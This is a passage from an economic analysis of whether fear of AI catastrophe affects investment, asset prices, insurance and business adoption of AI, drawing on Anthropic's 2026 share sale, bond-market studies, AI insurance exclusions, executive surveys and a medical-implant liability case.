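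The share sale may make Anthropic slightly more careful about accidents that people would survive. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and the sale brought in roughly $105 billion more. It can cover the damages from much larger accidents than the $1 billion developer in the earlier examples could, and it has more to lose by causing one. If it went bankrupt, though, victims might have to compete with suppliers of computing power for that money.

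### Why high spending does not settle the question

These figures show that fear of catastrophe has not stopped investment in frontier AI. That fear may have reduced investment, but the figures can't show whether it did, because nobody has observed what companies would have spent on an equally useful technology without that risk.

Total AI investment can't show by itself whether the risk of catastrophe has deterred investment. Suppose the four largest spenders invest $740 billion in 2026. If they would have invested $800 billion if AI posed no such risk, the risk has reduced their investment by 7.5%. If they would have invested $740 billion anyway, it has had no effect. If they would have invested $700 billion, it has increased their investment, perhaps because each company thinks its rivals are less careful.

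Comparing fear and investment across years doesn't isolate the effect of fear, because a more capable model can make AI look both more profitable and more dangerous. If the prospect of profit adds $100 billion to investment and fear removes $20 billion, investment rises by $80 billion while fear also rises. An analyst who compared the two would wrongly conclude that fear encourages investment.

Comparing companies can mislead in the same way. According to WGCU, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried it was not on a path to develop AI safely. They then built one of the world's largest AI developers. People who think AI will be extremely powerful are more likely both to fear it and to invest in it. Their fear may still have made them invest less than they otherwise would have.

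Investors who refuse to buy are also hard to detect. If a pension fund had declined to buy Anthropic shares because of the danger, another buyer would have taken them. Demand was nearly seven times the supply, so many investors could have stayed away without reducing the amount Anthropic raised, though they might have lowered the price.

Total spending would not show a shift from training new models to testing old ones. Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

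### Decisions to restrict or withdraw a model

Danger has more clearly affected who may use a model once it is built. In June 2026, Anthropic was offering its Mythos model only to selected organisations, and it extended access to about 150 more in over 15 countries, including some that run power, water and health services (company announcement, relayed on a personal blog in eido-askayo, 2026, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*). Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without similar safeguards.

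In November, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Anthropic's limited release is good evidence that a developer will restrict a model because of danger even while competing for customers, but much weaker evidence that danger reduces investment. Anthropic had already paid to train the model, and it could still sell Fable to most of its customers, so it gave up only part of the revenue. The safeguards also address misuse by hackers and people who want to make biological weapons, which a developer can reduce by refusing some requests. They would do less to reduce the danger from a model that its developer could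 not control.

The US government has restricted models too. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

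Anthropic chose to split its November model, but government action forced it to withdraw its models in June, so counting both as corporate caution would overstate how much fear restrains developers. Government action can still affect investment if companies expect more of it. Investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares five months after the June withdrawal, but that withdrawal lasted only 19 days, so we can't infer from it how they would respond to a two-year ban.

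### How a disaster would affect asset prices

Investors' fears might affect asset prices even if they don't affect spending. The theory comes from a 1985 finding by the economists Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott that American shares had earned about six percentage points a year more than safe bonds, far more than the economy's ordinary ups and downs seemed to justify. Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium: A Solution*, suggested that shareholders also want compensation for a small chance of economic collapse.

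Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, measured that chance from the wars and depressions of 35 countries. He counted every fall of at least 15% in output per person, and estimated that a country had a 1.7% chance of entering such a disaster in any year. The average fall was 29%. In the simplest version of the theory, the extra yearly return that investors demand on shares because of disasters is:

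p × b × [(1 − b)^(−γ) − 1]

Here p is the yearly chance of a disaster, b is the share of incomes and dividends it destroys, and γ, from Jones's models, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people grow richer.

Suppose AI brings a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's income and every company's dividends, and relative risk aversion (γ) is 3. Survivors would value an extra dollar eight times as much as people do now. Shares would therefore have to earn an extra 0.35 percentage points a year, seven times the expected loss of 0.05 points, because they would lose value when people need money most. Most of this compensation is for the worst disasters, since an equally likely one that cut incomes and dividends by 20% would require only about 0.02 points.

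Share prices may still not fall. People who fear such a disaster also want to save more, which in this example lowers the interest rate on safe bonds by 0.7 points. The return investors require on shares falls by 0.35 points, so share prices rise. Pinter's investors paid the same price despite the danger because he assumed a γ of 1. High share prices are therefore poor evidence that investors feel safe. The gap between the expected returns on shares and on safe bonds is a better guide, but nobody can observe expected returns directly.

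### What interest rates can reveal about extinction

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that covers extinction as well. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which they first circulated in 2023, they start from a standard formula for the interest rate after inflation:

r = ρ + δ + γg

In this formula, ρ measures people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer or to die have little reason to save for the future, so borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Long-term interest rates should therefore rise if investors expect AI to cause an economic boom or human extinction.

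The next table combines this formula with the disaster theory, again with γ at 3.

| What people come to expect | Interest rate on safe bonds | Extra return required on shares |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that halves incomes and dividends | Falls 0.7 points | Rises 0.35 points |
| A 0.1% yearly chance of extinction | Rises 0.1 points | No change |
| Growth one percentage point faster | Rises 3 points | No change |

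Chow and colleagues compared inflation-linked bonds with growth forecasts and found that interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. They argued that long-term rates in 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction soon.

That is fairly good evidence against a widespread belief in an imminent economic explosion, but weaker evidence against a widespread fear of extinction. The median AI researcher's 10% estimate has no date. If that risk were spread evenly over fifty years, it would be about 0.2% a year and would add only 0.2 points to interest rates, which often move that much within weeks for other reasons. If the whole 10% fell within the next decade, it would add about one point, which would be easier to notice. Fear of a disaster that people survive would lower rates and could hide the effect.

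In a newer study, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term American bond yields tended to fall after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. In their economic model, investors had either become less optimistic about growth or come to think extreme outcomes, including extinction, were less likely. The study found little sign that greater uncertainty about growth explained the fall. The result is suggestive at best, because there were few releases and investors may have expected some of them. But it does not support the idea that each new model makes bond investors more afraid of extinction.

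### Why almost nobody can bet on extinction

The economist Tyler Cowen has challenged people who predict an AI catastrophe to back their predictions with money. *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an Economist article published in Hindustan Times, explains that this is difficult because someone who bought protection against extinction could never collect, since both buyer and seller would be dead.

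The risk of extinction gives investors no financial reason to move their savings from AI shares into other assets. Suppose an AI share will be worth $150 if humanity survives, and a bond will be worth $100. A 10% chance of extinction reduces their expected values to $135 and $90, so the share is still worth one and a half times as much as the bond. The risk does give investors a reason to spend more and save less.

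An investor who expects extinction could borrow at a fixed rate for thirty years or bet that long-term bonds will fall in price. Either bet would make money if other people later became convinced that extinction was near, because interest rates would rise. But if they became convinced too late for the investor to spend the money, the investor would gain nothing from being right. Prices can therefore stay steady even if some investors are privately terrified.

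Investors can and do trade on milder dangers. According to the Economist article, fear of AI-assisted hacking has helped to double the share price of the security company CrowdStrike in six months, so in this case danger has attracted investment to firms that sell protection.

Investors also seem to have marked down companies that looked less able to handle AI's social risks. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) used companies' existing environmental, social and governance ratings to measure how well they managed such risks. In the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, shares in companies with low ratings returned four percentage points less than shares in companies with high ratings, after adjusting for how much each company stood to gain from AI. The difference came mainly from the ratings for data privacy and security. The prices of options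 that pay out when a share price drops also implied a greater risk of such drops than before the release.

This suggests that investors respond quickly to dangers that would cost some firms more than others, as data breaches and privacy lawsuits do and extinction would not.

### Uncertainty in the bond market

The most detailed evidence on uncertainty comes from corporate bonds. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied 10,245 bonds from 800 non-financial American companies from 2021 to 2024. They used a measure of how much of each company's work generative AI could do or help with, fixed at its level before ChatGPT's release, and compared how the companies' borrowing costs changed.

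The average credit spread, the extra interest a company pays compared with the US government, was 149 basis points, or 1.49 percentage points. After the release, spreads rose by 6.2 to 7.9 basis points for each standard deviation of exposure, relative to less exposed companies. One standard deviation is about 6 percentage points more of the workforce doing work that AI could affect. At 8 basis points, the most exposed companies would pay about $1.39 billion more a year on $1.74 trillion of bonds.

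Shareholders reacted the opposite way. The same increase in exposure was associated with share returns 0.55 percentage points a month higher after the release. Gandhi and colleagues argue that one kind of uncertainty explains both results. Exposed companies gained a chance to reorganise their work around AI, but nobody knew what it would cost or how often it would succeed.

Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $80 million. If reorganising is equally likely to leave it worth $140 million or $60 million, its average value is still $100 million, but the uncertainty makes its shares more attractive and its loans less so. Shareholders will get $60 million or nothing, so the average value of their stake rises from $20 million to $30 million. Lenders will get $80 million or $60 million, so the average value of their claim falls from $80 million to $70 million.

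In the year before ChatGPT's release, the spreads of more and less exposed companies moved together, except in one unusual month. Randomly shuffling the exposure scores among companies 1,000 times never produced an effect as large as the real one. The effect also remained in comparisons within the same industry and month.

None of this measures fear of catastrophe. The result came from work that AI could take over directly, and exposure to AI that only helps workers with secondary tasks had no clear effect. The cost of insuring against default rose clearly for one-year and three-year contracts, but not for contracts of five years or more. If lenders had been worried about much more powerful models in the future, the rise should have appeared in the longer contracts. Options that protect against very large falls in a share price became more expensive, but the price of ordinary options rose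 by a similar amount.

Gandhi and colleagues report, citing a companion study, that more exposed companies sharply reduced their net borrowing after the release. Their paper doesn't estimate capital spending. The drop in borrowing is consistent with the cut in investment described earlier, but a company can borrow less for other reasons, such as higher profits or more expensive loans.

The difference between shareholders and lenders does carry over to catastrophe. A lender to an AI developer would suffer from a ruinous accident but gain nothing extra from a great success, so uncertainty about survivable disasters should discourage lenders before shareholders. This matters more now that technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres.

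### The November fall in AI shares

On 5 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times, attributes the fall partly to investors' expectation that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US data-centre capacity due in 2028 at risk. Investors also doubted that smaller firms could keep raising money after interest rates had risen, and that spending on AI would pay off. The report does not list fear of an AI catastrophe among the reasons for the fall.

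CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the next sharp fall in AI stocks, on 25 November, to rising costs, heavy debts, expected regulation, proposed tariffs and higher inflation. Uncertainty about catastrophic risk was again not among the reasons. Lenders were already demanding a yield of almost 18% on bonds from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. Such a high yield is a serious obstacle to investment, but it reflects fear that CoreWeave won't repay its debts, which could happen without any catastrophe if demand is weak or interest is high.

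Fear of AI may have contributed indirectly, through politics. Business Today's *Wall Street bleeds* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on data centres and accused technology companies of "threatening humanity's future". Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted the new Democratic majority in the House to make pausing AI development a priority from its first day. If voters' fear of catastrophe makes a pause more likely, shareholders can lose money even if they don't fear catastrophe themselves.

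But Sanders also mentioned jobs and the environment, and many local opponents of data centres object to their use of electricity and water. No one has worked out how much of the fall came from each complaint. Anthropic warned investors about a similar mechanism. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes its warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. The company said stricter regulation might follow.

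### A study that could isolate the effect

News about AI's dangers usually comes with news about its abilities or future regulation, so an experiment would be the cleanest test. Researchers could ask people who approve investments at funds, banks and AI developers how much of a budget they would put into the same project. Everyone would see the same revenue forecast, but the researchers would randomly vary what they told each person about a possible $5 billion accident.

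| What experts say about the chance of an accident | What the owner would have to pay |
|---|---|
| All say 1% | All of the damage |
| Half say zero and half say 2% | All of the damage |
| All say 3% | All of the damage |
| Half say zero and half say 2% | No more than the firm's $1 billion in assets |

If people invested less when experts disagreed than when all the experts said 1%, the difference would measure the effect of uncertainty. If they invested less at 3% than at 1%, they would be responding to the larger expected loss. Comparing the two groups that saw experts disagree would show how much limited liability weakens the effect of uncertainty. The researchers could then repeat the experiment, telling half the participants that a rival would go ahead if they waited.

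Participants should gain or lose real money, since people may describe themselves as more cautious than they are. If answers typically differed from the average by 20 percentage points of the budget, the researchers would need about 250 people in each group for a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference between groups.

No experiment can make participants face extinction, and decisions about a few thousand dollars are a poor substitute for decisions about a data centre, so the researchers would also need records from real companies. They could look for safety tests that revealed a new danger in an existing model without revealing any new commercially useful ability. They would compare the developer's plans before and after the result, both for its most advanced models and for ordinary data centres that carry no such danger, and exclude cases in which a government responded at the same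 time. They would have to record separately the planned training budgets, the release dates and the terms investors offered, because a developer might postpone a release by three months without cutting its training budget.

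## Firms that use AI: liability, missing insurance and reported delay

A firm that uses AI may have to pay for mistakes it can't prevent. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives the example of software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient and invents an important detail. The doctor doesn't notice, and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. The hospital did not build the software and cannot repair it, but the family can still sue the hospital.

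Insurance normally makes such risks tolerable. Suppose the software saves a hospital $2 million a year but has a 1% yearly chance of causing $40 million in claims. If an insurer covers those claims for $600,000 a year, the hospital gains a steady $1.4 million a year. If no insurer will cover them and the hospital has only $25 million to pay with, it expects to pay an average of $250,000 a year and gain $1.75 million. The hospital is better off on average without insurance, which is an example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

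A company that cared only about average profit would therefore go ahead uninsured. But the hospital's managers may not accept a 1% chance each year of having to close, and its lenders may insist on insurance. A lack of insurance should mainly stop adopters that care strongly about survival or have promised others that they will stay insured.

### Why insurers struggle to spread AI losses

A chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of customers, whereas an employee's careless email reaches only one, as National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* points out. A fault in the underlying model can affect far more people, because many firms build on the same few models. Three providers account for over 80% of business deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting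 Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and so gains if businesses worry about being uninsured.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that the 500 largest American companies suffered $5.4 billion in direct losses.

Insurers can pay for accidents because accidents usually happen to different customers at different times. In this example, an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each firm has a 1% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer wants enough money to pay every claim in all but one year in 500. Its premiums must cover the expected claims plus a 5% annual return on the money its shareholders put at risk. The table compares firms whose AI systems fail independently with firms that share a model, where one fault affects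 every firm at once.

| | Failures are unrelated | Firms are split evenly among three models | All firms use one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer needs | $20 million | $333 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly premium per firm | $10,500 | $25,400 | $57,100 |

The expected loss is the same in every column, but a firm that shares one model with all the others pays more than five times as much for insurance. If the insurer had ten times as many customers, the first premium would fall to about $10,100 and the other two would be unchanged. Si (2026) explains in *AI-related systemic risks a challenge for insurance industry* that covering firms in different countries and industries, the usual way to spread risk, fails for the same reason if those firms run functionally identical AI systems.

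Businesses say they want insurance, but possibly not at that price. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) examined demand in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, whose members are the heads of insurance companies. According to the association, more than 90% of the businesses surveyed believed they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. For a firm that already spends $100,000 a year on insurance, 10% is $10,000, which is nearly enough for the first premium in the table but far too little for the other two. Firms that use AI heavily or have already had a serious incident were also more interested in buying insurance, which would push premiums up further.

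### Which AI risks are insurable

Insurers have a traditional checklist for deciding whether they can cover a risk. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce it to six conditions:

- losses happen by chance;
- the insurer can estimate how likely and how large they are;
- one customer's loss is largely independent of another's;
- the largest possible loss has a limit;
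- the buyer and the insurer can both accept the price;
- customers do not cause losses deliberately or stop taking care once they have insurance.

A hospital's occasional transcription error can meet all six conditions, but a catastrophic AI failure clearly does not meet the second or fourth and usually will not meet the third.

Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, makes a similar distinction in his study *Understanding AI risk*, which Homeland Security Newswire summarises in *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He considers operational errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses, along with some liability claims and cyberattacks that use AI. In his view, it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which nobody is clearly responsible, and extreme events with few precedents.

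Eling used four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which the number of cases grew 29.7% to 62.2% a year. Insurers can't base prices on those rates alone, because they also reflect wider use of AI and more thorough reporting. In one of the databases, incidents involved physical harm more than twice as often when no human was overseeing the system. Oversight may prevent injuries, though firms may also leave different kinds of work unsupervised.

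An insurer often can't tell in advance whether the AI errors it covers will be isolated or widespread. An invented detail in a patient's record, for example, might be a single mistake or the result of a fault that affects every hospital using the software. If the insurer protects itself by excluding all AI losses, the hospital loses its cover for ordinary AI mistakes too. Insurers' uncertainty about a rare, widespread failure can therefore discourage a hospital from using AI, even if its managers have never thought about catastrophe.

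### What insurers covered in 2026

Most insured businesses that use AI have some protection against AI losses through policies that neither promise to pay for them nor exclude them. Insurers call this silent cover. It accounts for more than 90% of the AI risks that insurers cover, according to the broker Aon, quoted in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article from October 2026 carried by Hindustan Times. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by Jones Day, a law firm that represents policyholders, lists AI losses that older policies may cover. For instance, insurance against employment claims may pay if an AI hiring tool discriminates, and product liability insurance may pay if a self-driving car crashes.

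Silent cover probably encourages adoption, since a firm can take on a new risk without paying a higher premium. Insurers may also underestimate the risk they are covering. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported having mature controls for AI agents, systems that act with little or no supervision.

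This protection has begun to shrink. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, published three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* describes what each one removes:

| Form | Losses from generative AI that the insurer no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
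| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

Some insurers have gone further. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion bars any claim arising from the actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", National Law Review reports. Read literally, that could include AI that a supplier used without telling its customer. Policyholders can argue that such broad wording is ambiguous, and American courts generally interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. Until a court decides, though, neither side knows who would pay, so a firm that adopts AI faces uncertainty about its insurance as well as about the AI.

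The exclusions are spreading but are not yet universal. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG told a state regulator it had "no plans to implement" the ones it had filed. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh, the largest insurance broker, warned insurers in October that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to buy elsewhere if an insurer did so. Policies usually last a year, so many firms will discover an exclusion only when they renew.

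A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re's pays up to $50 million for errors by AI models. That would be enough for many ordinary lawsuits, but it is less than half of the $110 million that the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking from Google over a false statement in an AI-written search summary. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers specialise in different dangers, such as models that lose accuracy, invented facts or deepfake fraud. They relied largely on insurers' public descriptions, so some of the cover they counted may prove narrower when a customer makes a claim.

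The biggest AI companies want policies worth billions of dollars and can afford them, according to George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo. But cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth", he told the Journal. The shortage affects developers first, and adopters indirectly, because a hospital that compensates its patients may find that the developer can't afford to reimburse it.

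Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb an AI-related loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central. But they can't price the risk that one faulty model triggers thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues think that individual businesses could buy cover in the billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards, but they expect the most extreme losses to need separate arrangements, such as a state backstop.

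### From missing insurance to a refused project

In the last step of the theory, a lender or purchasing department turns down an AI project because nobody will insure it. This step has much less evidence behind it than the earlier ones. Trout and colleagues compare AI insurance with terrorism insurance, and write that the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of September 2001 froze construction and grounded aircraft. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if insurers suddenly withdrew. The terrorism case shows that a sudden withdrawal can stop projects, but insurers are adding AI exclusions gradually, before any such disaster. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether missing insurance stops AI projects at hospitals and banks today.

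Rajiv Dattani, a co-founder of the AI insurer AIUC, says legal liability has already held back wider use of AI at larger companies. Others in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new insurance, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Dattani may well be right about some of his customers, but firms that approach an AI insurer are more likely than others to worry about liability.

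Insurers are pulling back from covering liability for what AI does, but they are competing to insure data centres, which Aon describes as "the insurance market's biggest ever opportunity". So the owner of a data centre can get the property insurance that lenders require even if the firms renting its computers can't insure their own use of AI.

### What executives say about delay

The best-known evidence of delay is a survey figure cited by Trout and colleagues, who write that some 60% of business leaders admit to having "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions". The figure comes from *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain* (Apotheker, 2026), where it refers only to chief executives. Apotheker is an executive at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI.

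BCG questioned 640 chief executives as part of a survey of 2,360 executives in 16 markets, most of them at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. BCG's slides from the survey, *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), give the wording of many questions but not this one. The 60% could give equal weight to a chief executive who postponed a chatbot by a month and one who shelved a medical system for three years.

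The same companies planned to spend about 1.7% of their revenue on AI in 2026, up from 0.8% the year before. If the investments didn't pay off within a year, 94% would continue investing and 6% would cut back. Health care companies planned to double their spending from 0.8% of revenue to 1.6%. Insurers planned to triple theirs from 0.6% to 1.9%, while their industry was deciding how much of its customers' AI risk to exclude from coverage. These plans are consistent with the reported delays, because part of the money may be for tests and trials.

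Executives also have personal reasons to press ahead. Half of the chief executives in BCG's survey thought their job depended on getting AI right. In a later BCG survey, 61% of 351 chief executives agreed that their board was rushing AI, according to EME Outlook's *Boston Consulting Group Survey Finds CEOs and Boards Divided*. A manager who falls behind competitors may soon lose the job, while a rare disaster will probably not happen during that manager's few years in charge.

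"Errors and malfunctions" sounds more like a wrong diagnosis than a catastrophe. BCG also asked all 2,360 executives to name the three AI risks that worried them most:

| Concern | Share of executives |
|---|---|
| Data privacy and cybersecurity | 53% |
| Lack of control or understanding of AI decisions | 41% |
| Regulation and compliance | 39% |
| Technological failure | 38% |
| Geopolitical instability | 17% |
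| Environmental impact | 13% |

None of these concerns is specifically about catastrophe. "Lack of control" might include AI that escapes human control, but an executive could equally choose it because a credit-scoring model doesn't explain its answers. Risk & Insurance's *Business AI Adoption Shifts Toward Risk-Aware Approach* reports that the insurance broker Gallagher found a similar ranking, with AI errors first, followed by data protection at 33% and legal liability at 31%.

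An older survey gives another reason to doubt that fear of catastrophe explains the 60%. In 2020, two years before the release of ChatGPT, more than half of executives said that emerging risks had slowed their use of AI, according to ASIS International's *Companies Adopting Artificial Intelligence Are Concerned About the Risks*. Their main worry was cybersecurity. The two surveys asked different people differently worded questions, so a difference of a few percentage points means little. But the share would probably have risen more if warnings about extinction had become a major cause of delay.

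These surveys cannot show whether fear of catastrophe delays adoption, because nobody asked the executives how large a loss they had in mind. They suggest that ordinary errors are a common reason for caution. A researcher could separate the two concerns by asking executives whether a delayed project would go ahead if an insurer covered every claim up to $50 million. Those who said yes would mostly be worried about ordinary losses, while those who said no might fear a larger loss or have a reason unrelated to liability.

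### How many firms use AI

Official figures suggest that most American businesses don't use AI, but the number that do is rising quickly. In a nationally representative survey by the U.S. Census Bureau, between 17% and 20% used it from December 2025 to May 2026 (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). By December 2026, 25% did, and 28.2% expected to be using it within six months, according to a Ukrainian summary of Goldman Sachs figures (UA.News, *Банк Goldman Sachs оцінив перевищення тренду зайнятості на дата-центрах у 319 тис*).

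Older figures aren't comparable with newer ones because the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and has since asked about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Even under the narrower question, use rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026).

The Census Bureau also asks firms about their plans, which allows a rough test for unexpected delay. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June roughly that share was using it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, and 25% were using it by December. If new fears or missing insurance had forced many firms to abandon their plans, adoption should have fallen short of these forecasts. The test misses firms that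 were already too afraid to plan any use of AI.

Adoption kept rising after insurers began adding exclusions in January, so the timing doesn't suggest a large effect either. But adoption might have risen faster without the exclusions, and their full effect will appear only as policies come up for renewal.

Large firms adopt AI more readily than small ones, even though they have more assets to lose in a lawsuit. Firms using AI make up less than a fifth of businesses but employ 32% of workers, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). This doesn't disprove Dattani's claim that liability holds large companies back, because they also have more money and technical staff to adopt AI with.

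AI adoption among small firms can be shallow. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had completed its training programme for small businesses. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 15% had built it fully into their main operations. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) adds that most AI users relied on ordinary chatbots, only 18% used agents, and 73% spent less than $100 a month or nothing.

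These owners are more active than most, which is probably why their adoption rate is so far above the official one. Still, most of them use AI in ways they can easily cancel, which fits the theory of sunk costs. Rural owners also faced a simpler obstacle, a lack of technical expertise, and 77% of all survey respondents said more training and resources would help.

### What happened when suppliers feared lawsuits

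Stronger evidence that fear of liability can suppress useful technology comes from medical implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Its implants had broken apart inside patients, who then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each implant. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost over $40 million.

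In a January 1993 letter, which Galasso and Luo reproduce, DuPont told its customers that it would restrict supplies to implant makers because of "unpredictable and excessive costs". Other suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason.

The two economists explain the withdrawal with a simple model. A supplier sells a material to implant makers, who would pay between zero and 1 for each unit. If every unit brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the most profitable price is:

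(1 + *l*) / 2

Without legal costs, the supplier charges 0.5 and half of the implant makers buy. If the legal cost *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier sells only to safer industries. The supplier loses little, because implants were a tiny part of its sales, but implant makers lose a material they may be unable to replace.

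To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They sorted 46,645 patents into 2,696 narrow categories and left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves might have discouraged inventors. Before 1990, the two groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected if the earlier difference had continued, a fall of 36%.

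Other explanations fit the evidence less well. A loss of patient confidence in implants should have hurt foreign inventors equally, but American implant patents fell further than foreign ones. Foreign firms could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. The number of implant operations did not fall noticeably either, yet applications to sell new high-risk implants dropped by about half in the two economists' preferred estimate. Patents for the plastics themselves did not fall, even at DuPont, so the suppliers kept inventing while their customers invented less.

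In 1998, Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers from implant lawsuits unless they help design or make the implant, or supply defective material. Implant patents recovered within four or five years. Galasso and Luo call this evidence "only suggestive", because implant makers had also found other materials and given suppliers stronger financial guarantees. Patenting didn't rise above its normal level afterwards, as it would have if inventors had only postponed their work, so the missing inventions were probably lost permanently.

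Earlier studies that Galasso and Luo review found that greater liability encouraged research and patenting on average, partly because firms developed safer products. Galasso and Luo's 2026 paper, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced launches of new devices in the affected categories but did not reduce patenting. The implant case was unusually harmful because large suppliers with little to gain withdrew a material that many smaller firms needed.

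Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again. Insurers may be the closest match to DuPont, because they sell something many industries need, earn little from AI risks so far and could face enormous claims. If insurers stop covering AI risks, firms that adopt AI could lose useful projects even though developers keep improving their models, just as work on plastics continued while work on implants shrank.

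The comparison with AI developers is weaker. Business customers are central to their income, so a developer is unlikely to stop selling to all of them, the way DuPont stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. It might refuse a small, risky use, such as setting drug doses without a doctor, or require the hospital to agree to pay any damages. An adopter can also switch to another model more easily than an implant maker could replace an approved material, unless every provider refuses the same use.

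In the implant study, Galasso and Luo also can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of expected loss, because their legal cost includes both expected damages and dislike of unknown odds, and the lawsuits increased both. The injuries were serious but happened to one patient at a time, and the suppliers survived. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 36% figure to AI or treat it as a measure of how people respond to a possible catastrophe.

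The legal protection would also suit AI developers less well than it suited DuPont. DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, so protecting it from lawsuits discouraged few useful precautions. An AI developer can test and change the model that causes the harm. Giving developers the same protection might make it easier for hospitals to buy AI, but the companies best able to prevent a failure would have less reason to do so.

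## Certificates, audits and proofs of safety

A hospital that can't insure against an AI system's mistakes might still buy the system if someone it trusted confirmed it was safe. Many proposals for testing and certifying AI are based on the hope that people who are now afraid to invest would do so if they could verify safety. In theory, an accurate test has this effect. But existing tests are better at finding ordinary faults than catastrophic ones, and an inaccurate test can lead someone to start a dangerous project sooner than they otherwise would have.

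### Why buyers mark down safe systems

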